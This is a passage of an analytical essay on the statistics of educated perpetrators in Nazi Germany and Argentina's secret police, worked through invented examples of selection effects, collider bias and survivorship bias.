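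Whether eight doctorates is a surprising number depends on how common doctorates were among senior officials in general. There seems to be no established figure for that, or for German lawyers as a whole, but it is easy to work out how much depends on it. If the fifteen were a random draw from senior officials, the chance of getting eight or more with doctorates would be:

| Share of senior officials with doctorates | Chance of eight or more among fifteen |
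|---|---|
| 20% | 0.4% |
| 30% | 5% |
| 40% | 21% |
| 50% | 50% |

If the base rate were 20%, the conference would look remarkably well educated, and that would need explaining, but at 50% it would look like any other meeting of senior German officials.

Reinhard Heydrich, the head of the RSHA, invited people because of the offices they held, so the fifteen who attended were not a random sample. Some of those he originally listed did not come, including Friedrich-Wilhelm Krüger, who commanded the SS and police in occupied Poland, and Leopold Gutterer of the Propaganda Ministry. If both had attended and neither had a doctorate, the share with doctorates would have been eight out of seventeen, or 47% instead of 53%. The share depends too much on whether two men attended to support a general claim about education and values.

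### The share of graduates among German men

The simplest denominator for the RSHA's leaders is all German men. The May 1939 census asked about education, so its tables may contain a good figure, but writers who cite Wildt's percentages don't usually compare them with one. The 1931 enrolment figures give a rough estimate. They imply that about one young person in forty went to university. Since 84% of the students were men, the same assumptions put the share of young men at about 4.4%, or one in twenty-three.

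That is probably too high for German men as a whole in 1939. Some students dropped out, the series in *Studierende an wissenschaftlichen Hochschulen 1914-1943/44* also includes foreigners, and older men had grown up when fewer people went to university. But 77% of Wildt's leaders were under forty in 1939, so a figure based on young men is a fairer comparison for them. A range of 2% to 4.4% seems reasonable as a rough estimate.

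Two-thirds of the RSHA's leaders were university-educated, so it had between 15 and 33 times as many graduates at the top as a random selection of German men would have had. Even a big error in the denominator would leave graduates heavily overrepresented. But this probably has little to do with graduates' values, as an invented example shows.

### A worked example with 1,000 senior posts

A hypothetical country has 1,000,000 men, of whom 20,000 are graduates. Graduates hold 600 of its 1,000 senior posts, because employers want degrees for such work. A hundred of the senior posts are in an apparatus that organises mass killing, and the men who hold them are the country's only perpetrators.

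The table gives two versions of this country. Graduates hold 60 of the killing posts in Version A and 45 in Version B.

| | Graduates | Non-graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Men in the country | 20,000 | 980,000 |
| Senior posts | 600 | 400 |
| Killing posts, Version A | 60 | 40 |
| Perpetrators among senior men, Version A | 10% | 10% |
| Killing posts, Version B | 45 | 55 |
| Perpetrators among senior men, Version B | 7.5% | 13.75% |

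In Version A, graduates make up 2% of the men but 60% of the perpetrators, so they are overrepresented by a factor of 30. This is only because their degrees helped them get senior posts. Among senior men, graduates and non-graduates are equally likely to be perpetrators. A historian who knew only the two percentages might instead conclude that education makes people dangerous, or at least that it offers no protection.

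In Version B, graduates are still 22.5 times overrepresented against the population, and a list of educated perpetrators would be almost as long and just as shocking. But senior graduates are only 0.55 times as likely as senior non-graduates to be perpetrators. Since graduates hold 60% of the senior posts, they would be expected to hold 60 of the 100 killing posts. Something about the graduates, or about how the posts were filled, reduced that number by a quarter, to 45.

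The two results in Version B are consistent. A graduate's chance of holding a senior post is 3%, while a non-graduate's is about 0.04%, so graduates are 73.5 times as likely to hold one. Among people in senior posts, graduates are 0.55 times as likely as non-graduates to be in the killing apparatus. Together, these ratios make a graduate in this country about 40 times as likely as a non-graduate to be a perpetrator. Graduates' much greater access to senior posts outweighs their lower likelihood of being in the killing apparatus once they hold one.

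A reader could not tell Version A from Version B by the population figures alone, 30 times and 22.5 times. Telling them apart requires the number of senior posts that graduates held in the first place, 600, which accounts of educated perpetrators almost never include.

### What the RSHA comparison would need

The same reasoning gives a formula. Let *g* be the share of graduates among the perpetrators, and *b* the share of graduates in the whole comparison group, including any perpetrators in it. The rate of perpetration among graduates, divided by the rate among non-graduates, is then

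[*g* / (1 − *g*)] ÷ [*b* / (1 − *b*)].

In Version B, *g* is 0.45 and *b* is 0.6, so the result is 0.82 ÷ 1.5, or 0.55, as before.

For the RSHA's leaders, *g* is about two-thirds, so the first bracket is about 2. The result then depends on *b*, the share of graduates among men in comparable posts. If half of those men were graduates, graduates were twice as likely as non-graduates to lead the RSHA. If two-thirds were, the two groups were equally likely to. If 80% were, graduates were half as likely, and if 90% were, they were less than a quarter as likely.

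So the same famous figure could mean that educated men were more willing than others to join the RSHA, much less willing, or equally willing. Nobody appears to have established the right value of *b*, partly because it isn't obvious which posts are comparable. The higher civil service traditionally recruited men with university training in law, so using it as the comparison would make *b* very high, and graduates would be underrepresented among the RSHA's leaders. But the RSHA also included the criminal police and the Gestapo, where a man could start as an ordinary policeman and work his way up, and few such men would have reached the top of a ministry. A fair comparison group would need a similar mixture of policemen, lawyers and party officials, and *b* would depend on the proportion of each.

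Doctorates raise the same problem. Half of the university-educated RSHA leaders held one, as did eight of the ten university-educated men at Wannsee. To know whether either share was high, we would need the rate among other university-educated German officials, preferably lawyers of the same age. Law doctorates were easy to get in the 1920s, which suggests that this rate may have been high but doesn't establish it.

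### Nazi Party and SS membership by profession

Nazi Party membership has much better denominators, because the party kept a card for every member. Bosshart, Deter and colleagues (2026) digitised the surviving cards for *Hysteresis and Selection in the Rise of Fascism*. The cards cover about 11 million people, about one in six German adults. Early members were mostly men and disproportionately middle class, but as the party grew it came to resemble the population in occupation and religion. SS members were still younger, better educated and more often professionals than ordinary party members, though this is partly because the SS demanded evidence of education for its higher ranks.

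Physicians stand out in most accounts. About 45% of them joined the Nazi Party, compared with about 25% of teachers, according to *Maxillofacial surgery's dark past in Nazi Germany*. This trade-press report from DrBicuspid covers a study of 187 German and Austrian surgeons, 62% of whom were party members. *Nazi doctors*, an online encyclopaedia article and a weaker source, reports that more than half of all German physicians were in the party by 1942, and that over 7% were in the SS, compared with less than 1% of the general population.

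These comparisons depend heavily on the denominator. Physicians, at 45%, were four and a half times as likely to join the party as the general population, which the same article puts at 10%, but that population includes children. The ratio drops to 2.7 when physicians are compared with adults, one in six of whom joined according to Bosshart and colleagues. Sex matters too, because most physicians and most party members were men. If four-fifths of the members were men, and men were half of all adults, then about 27% of adult men joined, and physicians were only 1.7 times as likely to do so. Teachers, at 25%, would be slightly below the average for men, but many teachers were women, so that comparison isn't fair either.

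The gap in SS membership shrinks in the same way. The SS recruited men, so if adult men were a third of the population, a rate of 1% overall means a rate of 3% among adult men. The physicians' rate is then a little over twice the comparison rate, instead of seven times. It is still well above that of other men, and the correction doesn't make the physicians' record look good, but the smaller gap suggests much more modest explanations.

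The persecution also shrank the denominators, because in 1933 the regime and the professional associations began driving Jews out of the professions. In *The Perils of Professionalism*, Jarausch (2012) gives the numbers affected, under the census's religious definition, as 1,443 engineers, 1,640 teachers and 3,030 lawyers. These were less than 1% of engineers and teachers but 16.25% of lawyers, which implies a total of about 18,600 lawyers. If 5,000 of those lawyers had joined the party, the purge would have raised the membership rate from 27% to 32% with no new members. The regime also expelled 6,000 to 7,000 Jewish doctors, which would have raised the rate among physicians and may be one reason estimates for physicians differ.

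### Why membership is a poor measure of perpetration

Even an exact membership rate would be a poor guide to who became a perpetrator. Eleven million people joined the party, and the great majority did not plan, order or carry out killings. Some of the worst perpetrators also joined late. Jasch and Kreutzmüller note that Müller, who ran the Gestapo, and Rudolf Lange, an RSHA officer who attended the Wannsee Conference, joined only after the party lifted its ban on new members in 1937. A researcher who used party membership in 1936 to measure commitment would have classed both men as uncommitted.

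People also joined for many reasons. Bosshart and colleagues used a language model to code 580 short autobiographies in which party members explained in 1934 why they had joined. National renewal or order appeared as a reason in 63% of them, social belonging in 53%, and antisemitism in only 26%. The writers were entering a prize competition and tended to be early, committed members, so these percentages don't describe the whole membership. If anything, one would expect antisemitism to be more prominent among early enthusiasts than among the millions who joined later. But some writers may have taken their antisemitism so much for granted that they didn't mention it as a reason.

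Physicians also had professional motives for joining. According to *The Nazification of German physicians, 1918-1937*, they expected the Nazis to raise their incomes, weaken the insurance bureaucracy and reduce unemployment by removing Jewish colleagues. *Why did so many German doctors join the Nazi Party early?* adds features of medicine itself, such as respect for authority and a concern with preventing contamination. Wanting a Jewish colleague's patients was not innocent, but if physicians joined because of their profession's economic interests and habits of thought, their membership rate is evidence about medicine in the 1930s, and it would be rash to treat it as evidence about what able people want.

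Membership in the Nazi professional leagues is even weaker evidence, because many members had no real choice. Jarausch describes how the lawyers' association, with about 15,000 members, voted under pressure to merge into the Nazi lawyers' league in 1933. The association of about 30,000 academically trained high-school teachers held out until 1936, when the authorities dissolved it and forced its members to join the Nazi teachers' league one by one. By 1937 about 81,000 of Germany's 222,000 engineers belonged to organisations under Nazi leadership, mostly because the Nazis had taken them over. Counting all of these people as Nazi professionals would measure how thoroughly the regime controlled each profession.

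Party membership is somewhat relevant to the killing. Bosshart and colleagues find that towns had more deportations and more Jewish emigration in years when more of their residents joined the party. But this correlation is at the level of towns, so it doesn't identify the people responsible. The new members may have helped, or the same local conditions may have encouraged both joining and persecution.

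A leading post in the RSHA is much closer to perpetration. According to *Generation of the Unbound*, it is hard to find an RSHA leader who did not serve in the occupied territories in an Einsatzkommando, a subunit of the killing squads. Walter Blume, a lawyer, ran the personnel department for the Gestapo and criminal police, then led a unit that killed thousands of Jews in the Soviet Union, and later commanded the German police in occupied Greece. For men like Blume, the numerator is reasonably good, and the only problem is the denominator.

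### Which comparison group answers which question

Each possible comparison group answers a different question, and no single one is right for all purposes.

Comparing perpetrators with all German men shows how much more often graduates ended up running the killing than other men did. This counts against the belief that universities alone will protect a country from atrocity, since the RSHA had no difficulty finding graduates. But the comparison is nearly useless for testing whether values are independent of intelligence, because it doesn't separate graduates' values from their access to power.

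Comparing the RSHA's leaders with men of similar rank elsewhere in the state removes most of the difference in access, but it raises two new difficulties. First, the RSHA chose its people, and it gave command of the killing squads to men it expected to interpret Heydrich's orders as he intended. A graduate outside the RSHA may never have been offered a post, so his absence doesn't show that he refused one. Second, it is hard to find a part of the German state uninvolved enough in the crimes to serve as the comparison. The Berlin ministries would be the natural choice, but Wilhelm Stuckart of the Interior Ministry and Roland Freisler of the Justice Ministry both attended the Wannsee Conference. If a study counts such men as non-participants, the two groups will look more alike than they were, and any real effect of education will seem smaller.

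Rank can also mislead. Suppose that non-graduates in the invented country could reach senior posts only through exceptional loyalty to the regime, while graduates could get there on their qualifications. The senior non-graduates would then be unusually fanatical, and Version B could arise even if education had no effect on anyone's values. The figure of 0.55 would correctly describe senior men, but it would be wrong to conclude that sending more people to university would have made them less willing to kill.

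The most informative group is people who had a real choice and declined. According to the Holocaust Education & Archive Research Team, Hans Ehlich and Erwin Weinmann were respected physicians with good incomes who gave up their practices for careers in the SS. They should be compared with physicians who had the same opportunity in the same years and stayed in practice. Similarly, the men of Reserve Police Battalion 101 who accepted their commander's offer to opt out should be compared with the men who stayed and shot. Both comparisons require a better measure of ability than a degree, for those who refused as well as those who took part. Such comparisons are hard to make because the regime had good reason to keep files on the people it employed and little reason to keep them on doctors who stayed in practice.

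## How organisations put educated people in charge

A regime's personnel files can at least show how it chose its staff. The sociologist Max Weber described bureaucracies that appoint officials for their technical qualifications, proved by examinations and diplomas, and promote them for seniority, achievement or both. None of these criteria concerns the purpose of the office, so a state that filled its posts this way would already have educated officials in place if it turned to mass killing.

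### Graduates in ordinary governments

Educated people run most governments, including harmless ones. In *Who Rules the World?* (2019), Gerring, Oncel and colleagues collected biographical data on 38,085 political leaders in 145 countries, mostly for the period 2010 to 2013. They scored each leader's education from 1 for primary school to 6 for a doctorate, with 4 for a university degree. The average across countries was 4.3. Most leaders had a university or postgraduate degree, few had a doctorate, and only 2% had come from blue-collar work.

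Supreme court judges scored highest for education, at 4.8, followed by cabinet members at 4.6. The one or two most powerful people in each country averaged 4.4, only slightly more than ordinary members of parliament at 4.2, so education did not simply rise with power. The highest-scoring offices are usually filled by appointment and call for expertise, which roughly fits Weber's account.

Researchers disagree about whether democracies have more educated leaders than dictatorships. Besley and Reynal-Querol, in *Do democracies select more educated leaders?* (2011), studied more than 1,400 national leaders between 1848 and 2004. After allowing for lasting differences between countries and for changes over time, they found democracies about 20% more likely to select highly educated leaders. Gerring and colleagues found almost no difference, with an average education score of 4.3 on a six-point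 scale in both kinds of regime. The two results may be compatible, because Besley and Reynal-Querol studied only national leaders over a century and a half, while Gerring and colleagues studied a much wider group at one point in time. Democracies and dictatorships could also have the same average score but different shares of leaders with the highest degrees.

On either account, a dictatorship with many graduates near the top is not unusual today. University education was far rarer in 1942, so we can't use the modern averages to estimate what share of graduates to expect in the RSHA. They do suggest that we should look first at how governments recruit to explain its many graduates, and only then at anything peculiar to killers.

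### Entry, promotion and assignment

Some posts require a particular credential. In the data of Gerring and colleagues, 90% of supreme court judges had studied law, compared with 16% of members of parliament. The credential requirement can explain this gap even if lawyers have no unusual desire to be judges. At Auschwitz, the SS gave the task of selecting prisoners to its physicians, so the people who did it had medical training. Their training doesn't show that physicians were more willing to do it than other professions. The selectors would still have been physicians if ninety-nine physicians in a hundred would have refused, provided that the SS could find enough among the rest.

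Promotion then adds to any advantage graduates have at entry. If 4% of an organisation's recruits are graduates, and graduates are three times as likely as others to win each promotion, they will make up 11% of the second rank, 27% of the third, 53% of the fourth and 77% of the fifth. A historian who studied only the fifth rank would find mostly graduates, though they might have been promoted more often only because they were better at drafting memos.

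Such a concentration could hide a moral effect of education, as in Version B of the earlier example. If the organisation began to kill people, and a third of the graduates in the fifth rank resigned in disgust while nobody else did, graduates would still make up 69% of that rank.

There is good evidence that early performance can determine promotion even in the army of a repressive state. *Why Underachievers Dominate Secret Police Organizations* (Scharpf and Gläßel, 2019) examined the careers of Argentine army officers who served under the dictatorship of the 1970s and early 1980s. Those who had graduated near the top of their military academy class were much more likely to become generals, while most of those near the bottom left the army in the middle ranks. Scharpf and Gläßel suggest that, in general, this happens because superiors can observe competence but cannot directly observe loyalty.

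Promotion in the SS was less orderly. Ziegler found that "old fighters", who had joined the Nazi movement before it took power in 1933, rose through the officer ranks beside men who became supporters only afterwards. People could rise in the SS whom an ordinary ministry would have kept in junior posts. A degree was therefore one of several ways to rise, and the multiplication above describes a ministry better than the SS as a whole.

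Finally, the organisation gives harmful tasks to whoever holds the relevant post. *Revisiting the Holocaust Perpetrators* (Browning, 2011) lists officials whose existing jobs came to include work on the deportations. Railway staff scheduled one-way charter trains. Municipal officials collected the deportees' labelled apartment keys and ration books, and passed their perishable food to the local German Red Cross. Diplomats asked foreign governments to declare no interest in their Jewish citizens living under German control. Someone who had become a railway official in 1930 had presumably shown that he could handle timetables. Because his schooling reflects what the railway required in 1930, we can infer very little from it about who would want to deport people in 1942.

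This explains how such men came to face the choice, but not how they chose. Browning points out that in decades of trials, defence lawyers never documented a case of anyone suffering the dire punishment they claimed for refusing to kill unarmed civilians. Many officials did more than their routines required. Even very junior ones solved problems on their own initiative, and some of the experts who planned towns and landscapes in occupied Poland saw killing Jews as part of improving the area. Staying in the post and doing the work well is therefore some evidence about a man's values, although being given the post is not.

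A post can also change the person who holds it. Psychologists have found that people who act against their own standards feel distress, and often relieve it by changing their beliefs when they can't change what they have done. Browning uses this to explain how men who at first only complied with criminal orders could become true believers. If Browning is right, a senior official's zeal in 1943 might have come from his work since 1939. A researcher who measured that zeal only in 1943 would mistake an effect of the post for a reason the man held it.

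Assigning posts at random would be the best way to separate the effects of a post from the effects of selection. Philip Zimbardo's Stanford prison experiment did roughly that, dividing volunteers with normal psychological test results into guards and prisoners by chance. About a third of the guards became enthusiastically cruel, and fewer than a fifth treated the prisoners kindly when they could. Critics have since argued that the experimenters encouraged the guards to be harsh, so those proportions deserve little weight. The RSHA's posts, moreover, were not assigned at random. Browning distinguishes its leaders from the bureaucrats, describing them as activists who sought leading roles and helped to shape the policies they carried out.

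### From the RSHA's offices to Battalion 101

If organisations sort people this way, schooling should differ sharply between the top and bottom of the same killing operation, and it seems to have. About two-thirds of the RSHA leaders in Wildt's study had been to university. According to the project description *Generation of the Unbound*, they came from Germany's normal middle-class elite and were "not a collection of failures" from the edge of society.

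Reserve Police Battalion 101, by contrast, drew on reserve policemen, whom Browning places among the "ordinary men" that the state conscripted more or less at random and who represented a cross-section of German society. If 2% to 4.4% of German men had been to university, as estimated earlier, a true cross-section of 500 men would include 10 to 22 who had. The real number may have been lower, because the reservists were mostly middle-aged.

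The SS officers whom Ziegler studied fall somewhere between these extremes. Browder's research on the Gestapo and the SD, as Scharpf and Gläßel report it, suggests that the sorting continued inside the secret police. Its leaders deliberately gave well-educated members administrative posts and left hands-on repression to men with poor records. This division became less clear during the war, when nearly all the RSHA's leaders also spent time in the killing units.

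The RSHA and Battalion 101, at opposite ends of this gradient, took part in the same crime. Most of the difference in their schooling probably comes from the work they did, because drafting deportation plans requires long training that shooting unarmed people does not. Someone who had read only about the RSHA might therefore blame genocide on intellectuals, or on people with little schooling if they had read only about Battalion 101.

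The gradient can't show whether education made men more or less willing. The RSHA chose its leaders, many of whom sought their posts, while the men of Battalion 101 were called up. According to Browning, ordinary men in this position killed "in overwhelming proportions", so willingness was high at the bottom as well as at the top. The battalion had perhaps a dozen graduates, so even a perfect record of who accepted Major Trapp's offer would leave much doubt about education's effect.

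### Bueno de Mesquita's model of terrorist recruitment

The economics of terrorism explains more exactly how selection can hide the effect of education. In *The Quality of Terror*, Bueno De Mesquita (2005) sought to reconcile two seemingly contradictory findings. Terrorist operatives are not usually poor or badly educated, yet terrorism is more common where economic opportunities are scarce and during recessions. If poverty drives people to terrorism, one might expect terrorists to be poor.

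His model has three parties: a government, a terrorist organisation and the people who might volunteer for it. In the model, people with low ability or little education are the most likely to volunteer, presumably because they have less to give up. But the organisation wants effective operatives, so it screens the volunteers for quality. The operatives it picks can therefore be better educated than the volunteers as a whole, and neither poor nor uneducated compared with the general population.

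An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Of 10,000 people who might volunteer, 2,000 are educated. Education halves willingness, so 5% of the educated people volunteer, compared with 10% of the rest. That gives 100 educated volunteers and 800 others. The group accepts 60 of the educated volunteers and only 40 of the others.

| | Educated | Others | Share educated |
|---|---|---|---|
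| Potential volunteers | 2,000 | 8,000 | 20% |
| Volunteers | 100 | 800 | 11% |
| Operatives | 60 | 40 | 60% |

The operatives are three times as likely to be educated as the people around them, even though education made people half as willing to join. A researcher who compared the two groups would wrongly conclude that education made people more willing to join.

The ratio of educated to uneducated operatives equals the ratio of educated to uneducated people in the population, multiplied by the ratios of their volunteering rates and their acceptance rates. In the example, these are 0.25, 0.5 and 12, and their product is 1.5, or 60 educated operatives for every 40 others. If education instead doubled willingness and the group were only three times as likely to accept an educated volunteer, the product would be 0.25 × 2 × 3, which is again 1.5. Educated people can therefore make up 60% of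 operatives whether education makes people less willing to volunteer or more willing. Distinguishing the two cases requires a count of all the volunteers, including those the group turned away.

In Bueno De Mesquita's model, a government crackdown discourages volunteers by making attacks less effective, but it also encourages them by damaging the economy and stirring up ideological opposition. Either effect may be larger. If a crackdown puts educated people out of work, the group may have better-qualified volunteers to choose from, and the average education of its operatives could rise without any change in what educated people value.

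A model of this kind shows that screening can produce educated terrorists from a pool of mostly uneducated volunteers, but not that it did so in any particular group. The economist Jean-Paul Azam explains educated terrorists through students' own choices about education instead of the group's screening, which Bueno de Mesquita's model relies on. In Azam's model, students decide how much education to get, knowing that they may one day destroy its value by killing themselves in an attack.

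Like Bueno de Mesquita's terrorist group, the RSHA could choose among people who wanted to serve. Its leaders may have had a further reason to favour the well qualified. A physician who gives up a good income to work for the SS, as Ehlich and Weinmann did, shows commitment in a way that an unemployed clerk cannot. If Heydrich's officials took such sacrifices as a sign of loyalty, the educated men they chose would have been more committed to the SS than most members of their professions.

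### Loyalty against competence

Rulers may also have reasons to avoid able people. Hannah Arendt argued that totalitarian regimes replace talented people with mediocrities because their lack of talent best guarantees their loyalty. An officer of the Greek military police, quoted by Scharpf and Gläßel, said of its recruits, "We don't want clever people. We want mediocrities."

Scharpf and Gläßel summarise several explanations by political scientists and economists for why a ruler would want less competent officials. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin (2011) argue that a dictator fears clever officials will use their competence to overthrow him. Alexei Zakharov (2016) argues that skilled officials expect any successor to need them too, so they may do nothing when the ruler is in danger. R. Blake McMahon and Branislav Slantchev (2015) argue instead that a ruler always does better to hire skilled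 guardians and limit their resources. In their view, a ruler hires an incompetent guardian only when he mistakes him for a competent one. The dispute has been hard to settle because the quantities in these theories are difficult to measure.

Scharpf and Gläßel explain why some officers choose to join the secret police. Armies and police forces have many junior posts and few senior ones, and some force out officers whom they repeatedly pass over for promotion, so an officer with a weak record faces early retirement. Secret police work is unpleasant, stigmatised and psychologically hard, so officers with good prospects avoid it. This gives officers with poor prospects a chance to prove their zeal with little competition from abler colleagues.

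To test this, they studied Intelligence Battalion 601, the army unit at the centre of Argentina's secret repression between 1975 and 1983, which spied on, abducted and "disappeared" thousands of people. They traced all 4,287 officers who graduated from the army's academy between 1947 and 1975 and found that 152 of them, or 3.5%, served in the battalion. They ranked every officer within his graduating class, from 0 for the best cadet to 100 for the worst, and estimated how the chance of serving in the battalion changed with that rank. They also accounted for the officer's branch, his age on entering the academy, the literacy rate in his home province, and the length and political context of his training.

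An otherwise average infantry officer had an estimated 2.5% chance of serving in Battalion 601 if he had finished top of his class, and a 9% chance if he had finished last. The margins of error are fairly wide, at 2% to 4% for the top cadets and 5% to 14% for the bottom ones, but they do not overlap.

Several other results fit the career explanation. Officers with poor academy records were less likely to receive the advanced training that led to high rank, and more likely to retire. Scharpf and Gläßel found that battalion members served 16 months longer on average than matched officers of similar standing who had never joined, and retired at higher ranks. Within the battalion, a poor academy record no longer held back promotion. Commanders also tended to send new members with weak records to the department that ran the capture-or-kill missions. This is some evidence that the regime wanted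 underachievers for the worst work, in addition to underachievers wanting the job.

This study is much better designed than a list of perpetrators because it includes officers who could have served in the battalion but did not. But class rank explains only a small part of who joined. Even among the lowest-ranked infantry officers, about 91% never served in the battalion, and the full set of variables did little to predict which ones would. The academy grade also combined academic work and military leadership (about 80%) with athletics and discipline, so a low-ranked cadet might have been bright but badly behaved.

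The choice of comparison group matters here as much as it did for Germany. All 152 men had graduated from an officer academy, so they would count as educated perpetrators when compared with Argentines in general, and they appear as underachievers only when compared with their fellow officers.

The results also don't show that the best cadets had better values. Scharpf and Gläßel argue that able officers stayed away because they had more attractive careers available. Many of these officers rose to high rank in the army, whose command directed the battalion, so a study of the men who gave the orders might find many high achievers. Career interests may explain both why able officers avoided Battalion 601 and why able lawyers joined the RSHA.

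That helps to reconcile the Argentine results with Wildt's. Career pressure usually falls on people with poor records, but in the last years of the Weimar Republic it fell on well-qualified graduates too. The SS could then attract graduates who in better times would have joined a ministry or a law firm. Browder describes similar pressure on ordinary policemen, who sought to join the Gestapo because too many senior men were ahead of them for promotion.

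In both Bueno de Mesquita's model and the Argentine study, people with poor prospects are the readiest to volunteer, but the organisations treat them differently. A small terrorist group planning a difficult attack turns away the less able, while a regime worried about disloyalty may welcome them. Scharpf told the University of Copenhagen (2026), in an interview about his later book with Gläßel, that the career logic also applies to terrorist organisations, criminal networks and companies. That is plausible as an account of who volunteers, but the Argentine data can't show how such groups choose among volunteers.

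### Why people of equal rank can mislead

Comparing people of the same rank can be extremely misleading if graduates and non-graduates reach that rank by different routes.

In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 candidates for senior posts, half are able and half are zealous supporters of the regime. The two traits are unrelated, so there are 250 people with each combination. The regime promotes everyone who has at least one of the traits.

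| | Zealous | Not zealous | Share zealous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able candidates | 250 | 250 | 50% |
| Other candidates | 250 | 250 | 50% |
| Able people promoted | 250 | 250 | 50% |
| Others promoted | 250 | 0 | 100% |

Ability and zeal are unrelated among the candidates. Among the 750 people promoted, half of the able are zealous, but all of the less able are, because the regime had no other reason to promote them. A historian who compared senior officials of equal rank would wrongly conclude that ability protects people from fanaticism. Statisticians call this collider bias, a false association between two traits that appears when one looks only at people selected for having at least one of them.

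Real regimes have worked partly in this way. Alexandru Drăghici, a former interior minister of Romania, admitted that his secret police agents had little training or general knowledge, but thought their "powerful revolutionary enthusiasm" made up for it. If an organisation took some people for their enthusiasm and others for their qualifications alone, its least educated agents would look the most fanatical, whatever the relation between education and fanaticism in Romania as a whole. The SS may have been similar, if its old fighters rose through long service to the movement and its graduates through their degrees.

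The distortion can also work in the opposite direction. Suppose officers join a secret police unit either because their careers have stalled or because they are zealous. Able officers with good prospects would join only out of zeal, while many of the others would join to rescue their careers. If something like this happened in Battalion 601, its few star cadets would have been its most committed members. A historian who studied only the battalion might wrongly conclude that intelligence makes people fanatical.

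Whether a given promotion rule creates a false association, and in which direction, depends on four chances of promotion: for people with both traits, with neither, with ability alone and with zeal alone. If the traits are unrelated among the candidates, the odds that an able official is zealous, divided by the same odds for other officials, equal

(chance with both × chance with neither) ÷ (chance with ability alone × chance with zeal alone).

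A result of 1 means no distortion, as when the chance of promotion is 10% with neither trait, 20% with only one and 40% with both. In the table above, nobody without either trait wins promotion, so the result is 0, the most extreme distortion possible in that direction. If the regime instead seeks people with both traits, promoting 80% of them and 10% of everyone else, the result is 8. Of the able officials, 89% would then be zealous, compared with 50% of the others, so ability would appear to go with zeal even though the two were unrelated among the candidates.

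The RSHA may have been closer to this last case. By Wildt's account, its leaders were both capable and committed. If Heydrich insisted on both traits, a comparison of officials within the RSHA would make educated men look more fanatical than they were as a class. If less educated men could reach the same rank only through exceptional zeal, the same comparison would make educated men look more moderate. We can't tell which way to correct the comparison without knowing the selection rule.

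The safest method is to measure ability and zeal before the organisation chooses anyone, and to follow everyone it could have chosen. Scharpf and Gläßel came close by starting with whole graduating classes. Their measure of ability predates the dictatorship, but they had no direct measure of zeal. Instead, they used an officer's branch of the army as a rough guide to his class and politics, and his training under earlier military governments as a guide to his exposure to doctrines of repression. The academy had also selected its cadets before ranking them. If it admitted some for talent and others for nationalism, that selection would already have created a false association between the two traits among its graduates.

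## Which perpetrators the historical record preserves

The Argentine academy kept a record of every graduate, whether or not he later did any harm. Most accounts of perpetrators start instead with an atrocity and the people someone wrote about. To appear on a list of educated perpetrators, a person must succeed in doing great harm, and then someone must record his part in it. Ability could affect both steps even if it had no effect on what people want.

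### Plans that fail for want of skill

Someone who wants to commit mass murder but can't find followers, money or weapons usually leaves little for a historian to discover. Studying only the cases that succeeded or were recorded creates survivorship bias, which can be large.

In a hypothetical population of 100,000 people, 20,000 are able. Ability makes people less likely to want to do great harm, so 1% of the able intend it, compared with 2% of the rest. But ability also makes people better at carrying out their plans, so 10% of the able people who intend great harm commit a large atrocity, compared with only 0.5% of the others who intend it.

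| | Able | Others | Share able |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20,000 | 80,000 | 20% |
| Those who intend great harm | 200 | 1,600 | 11% |
| Those who carry out a large atrocity | 20 | 8 | 71% |

Able people are half as likely as others to intend harm, and yet they commit 71% of the atrocities.

Now suppose ability has no effect on intent, and 1.8% of each group intend great harm. The total is again 1,800 people, 360 of them able. With the same success rates, there would be 36 able perpetrators and about 7 others, so 83% of perpetrators would be able.

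A perpetrator picked at random is therefore slightly more likely to be able if intent is independent of ability (83%) than if it is not (71%), a likelihood ratio of about 1.17. A reader who began by thinking the two populations equally likely should give independence a probability of 54% after learning that a randomly picked perpetrator was able. Even that is too high if the writer went looking for an able perpetrator, since both populations contain plenty of them.

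A less able perpetrator would be more informative. Less able people make up 29% of perpetrators in the first population and 17% in the second, so one such case favours the view that ability protects by a ratio of about 1.7. Among people who tried and failed, about 10% were able in the first population and 18% in the second, so one able person who failed would favour independence by a ratio of about 1.8. Much of the evidence about intent therefore comes from people who failed, and historians know least about them. Police files on foiled plots would help, although the police presumably catch clumsy plotters more easily than careful ones.

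### How the result changes with the assumptions

As with terrorist recruitment, the ratio of able perpetrators to others is the product of the ratios for population (0.25), intent (0.5) and success (20). This comes to 2.5, or 20 able perpetrators for every 8 others.

The ratio for success, which is how much more often able people succeed, matters a great deal, and there seems to be no good estimate of it. The next table changes only this ratio.

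| Able people's advantage in succeeding | Share able if ability halves intent | Share able if intent is independent | Likelihood ratio from one able perpetrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 20% | 1.80 |
| 4 times | 33% | 50% | 1.50 |
| 20 times | 71% | 83% | 1.17 |
| 100 times | 93% | 96% | 1.04 |

The more skill an atrocity requires, the less its perpetrator's ability shows about how intelligence relates to values. If only a very able person could have committed it, the perpetrator would be very able whatever that relationship is.

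The other assumptions also matter. If ability cut intent to a tenth instead of a half, able people would make up only a third of the perpetrators, and finding an able one would favour independence by a factor of 2.5. A very strong protective effect would still be detectable despite this filter. If ability halves intent but only 5% of people count as able, the ratio also rises, to about 1.5.

In the Holocaust, the size of the advantage depended on the job. It must have been small for the men who did the shooting. Hilary Earl notes in *The Nuremberg SS-Einsatzgruppen Trial, 1945-1958* that neither the leaders nor the ordinary members of the Einsatzgruppen had much formal military training. Planning deportations across a continent took more skill, but an incompetent RSHA official could rely on competent colleagues, and the deportations he worked on would have gone ahead anyway. The success filter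 is probably strongest for people who had to build something themselves, such as a terrorist group or a weapons programme. Such people are common on lists that, like Armstrong's, cover many countries and periods.

### How Ferencz chose the Einsatzgruppen defendants

Trials do much to determine which perpetrators of an atrocity become known. The Einsatzgruppen trial of 1947–48 is one of the main sources of stories about educated killers, and it came about partly by chance. According to Earl's doctoral dissertation (2002), the Americans had planned a general trial of SS leaders. They changed their minds because investigators happened to find the Einsatzgruppen's own reports of their killings, and because Otto Ohlendorf, who had commanded one of the four groups, confessed.

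About 3,000 men had served in the Einsatzgruppen, but the dock had only 24 seats. The chief prosecutor, Benjamin Ferencz, chose defendants partly by education, if his account in *Preparing for Trial* is accurate. He writes that he mainly went after officers of the highest rank and "the most educated killers we could lay our hands on".

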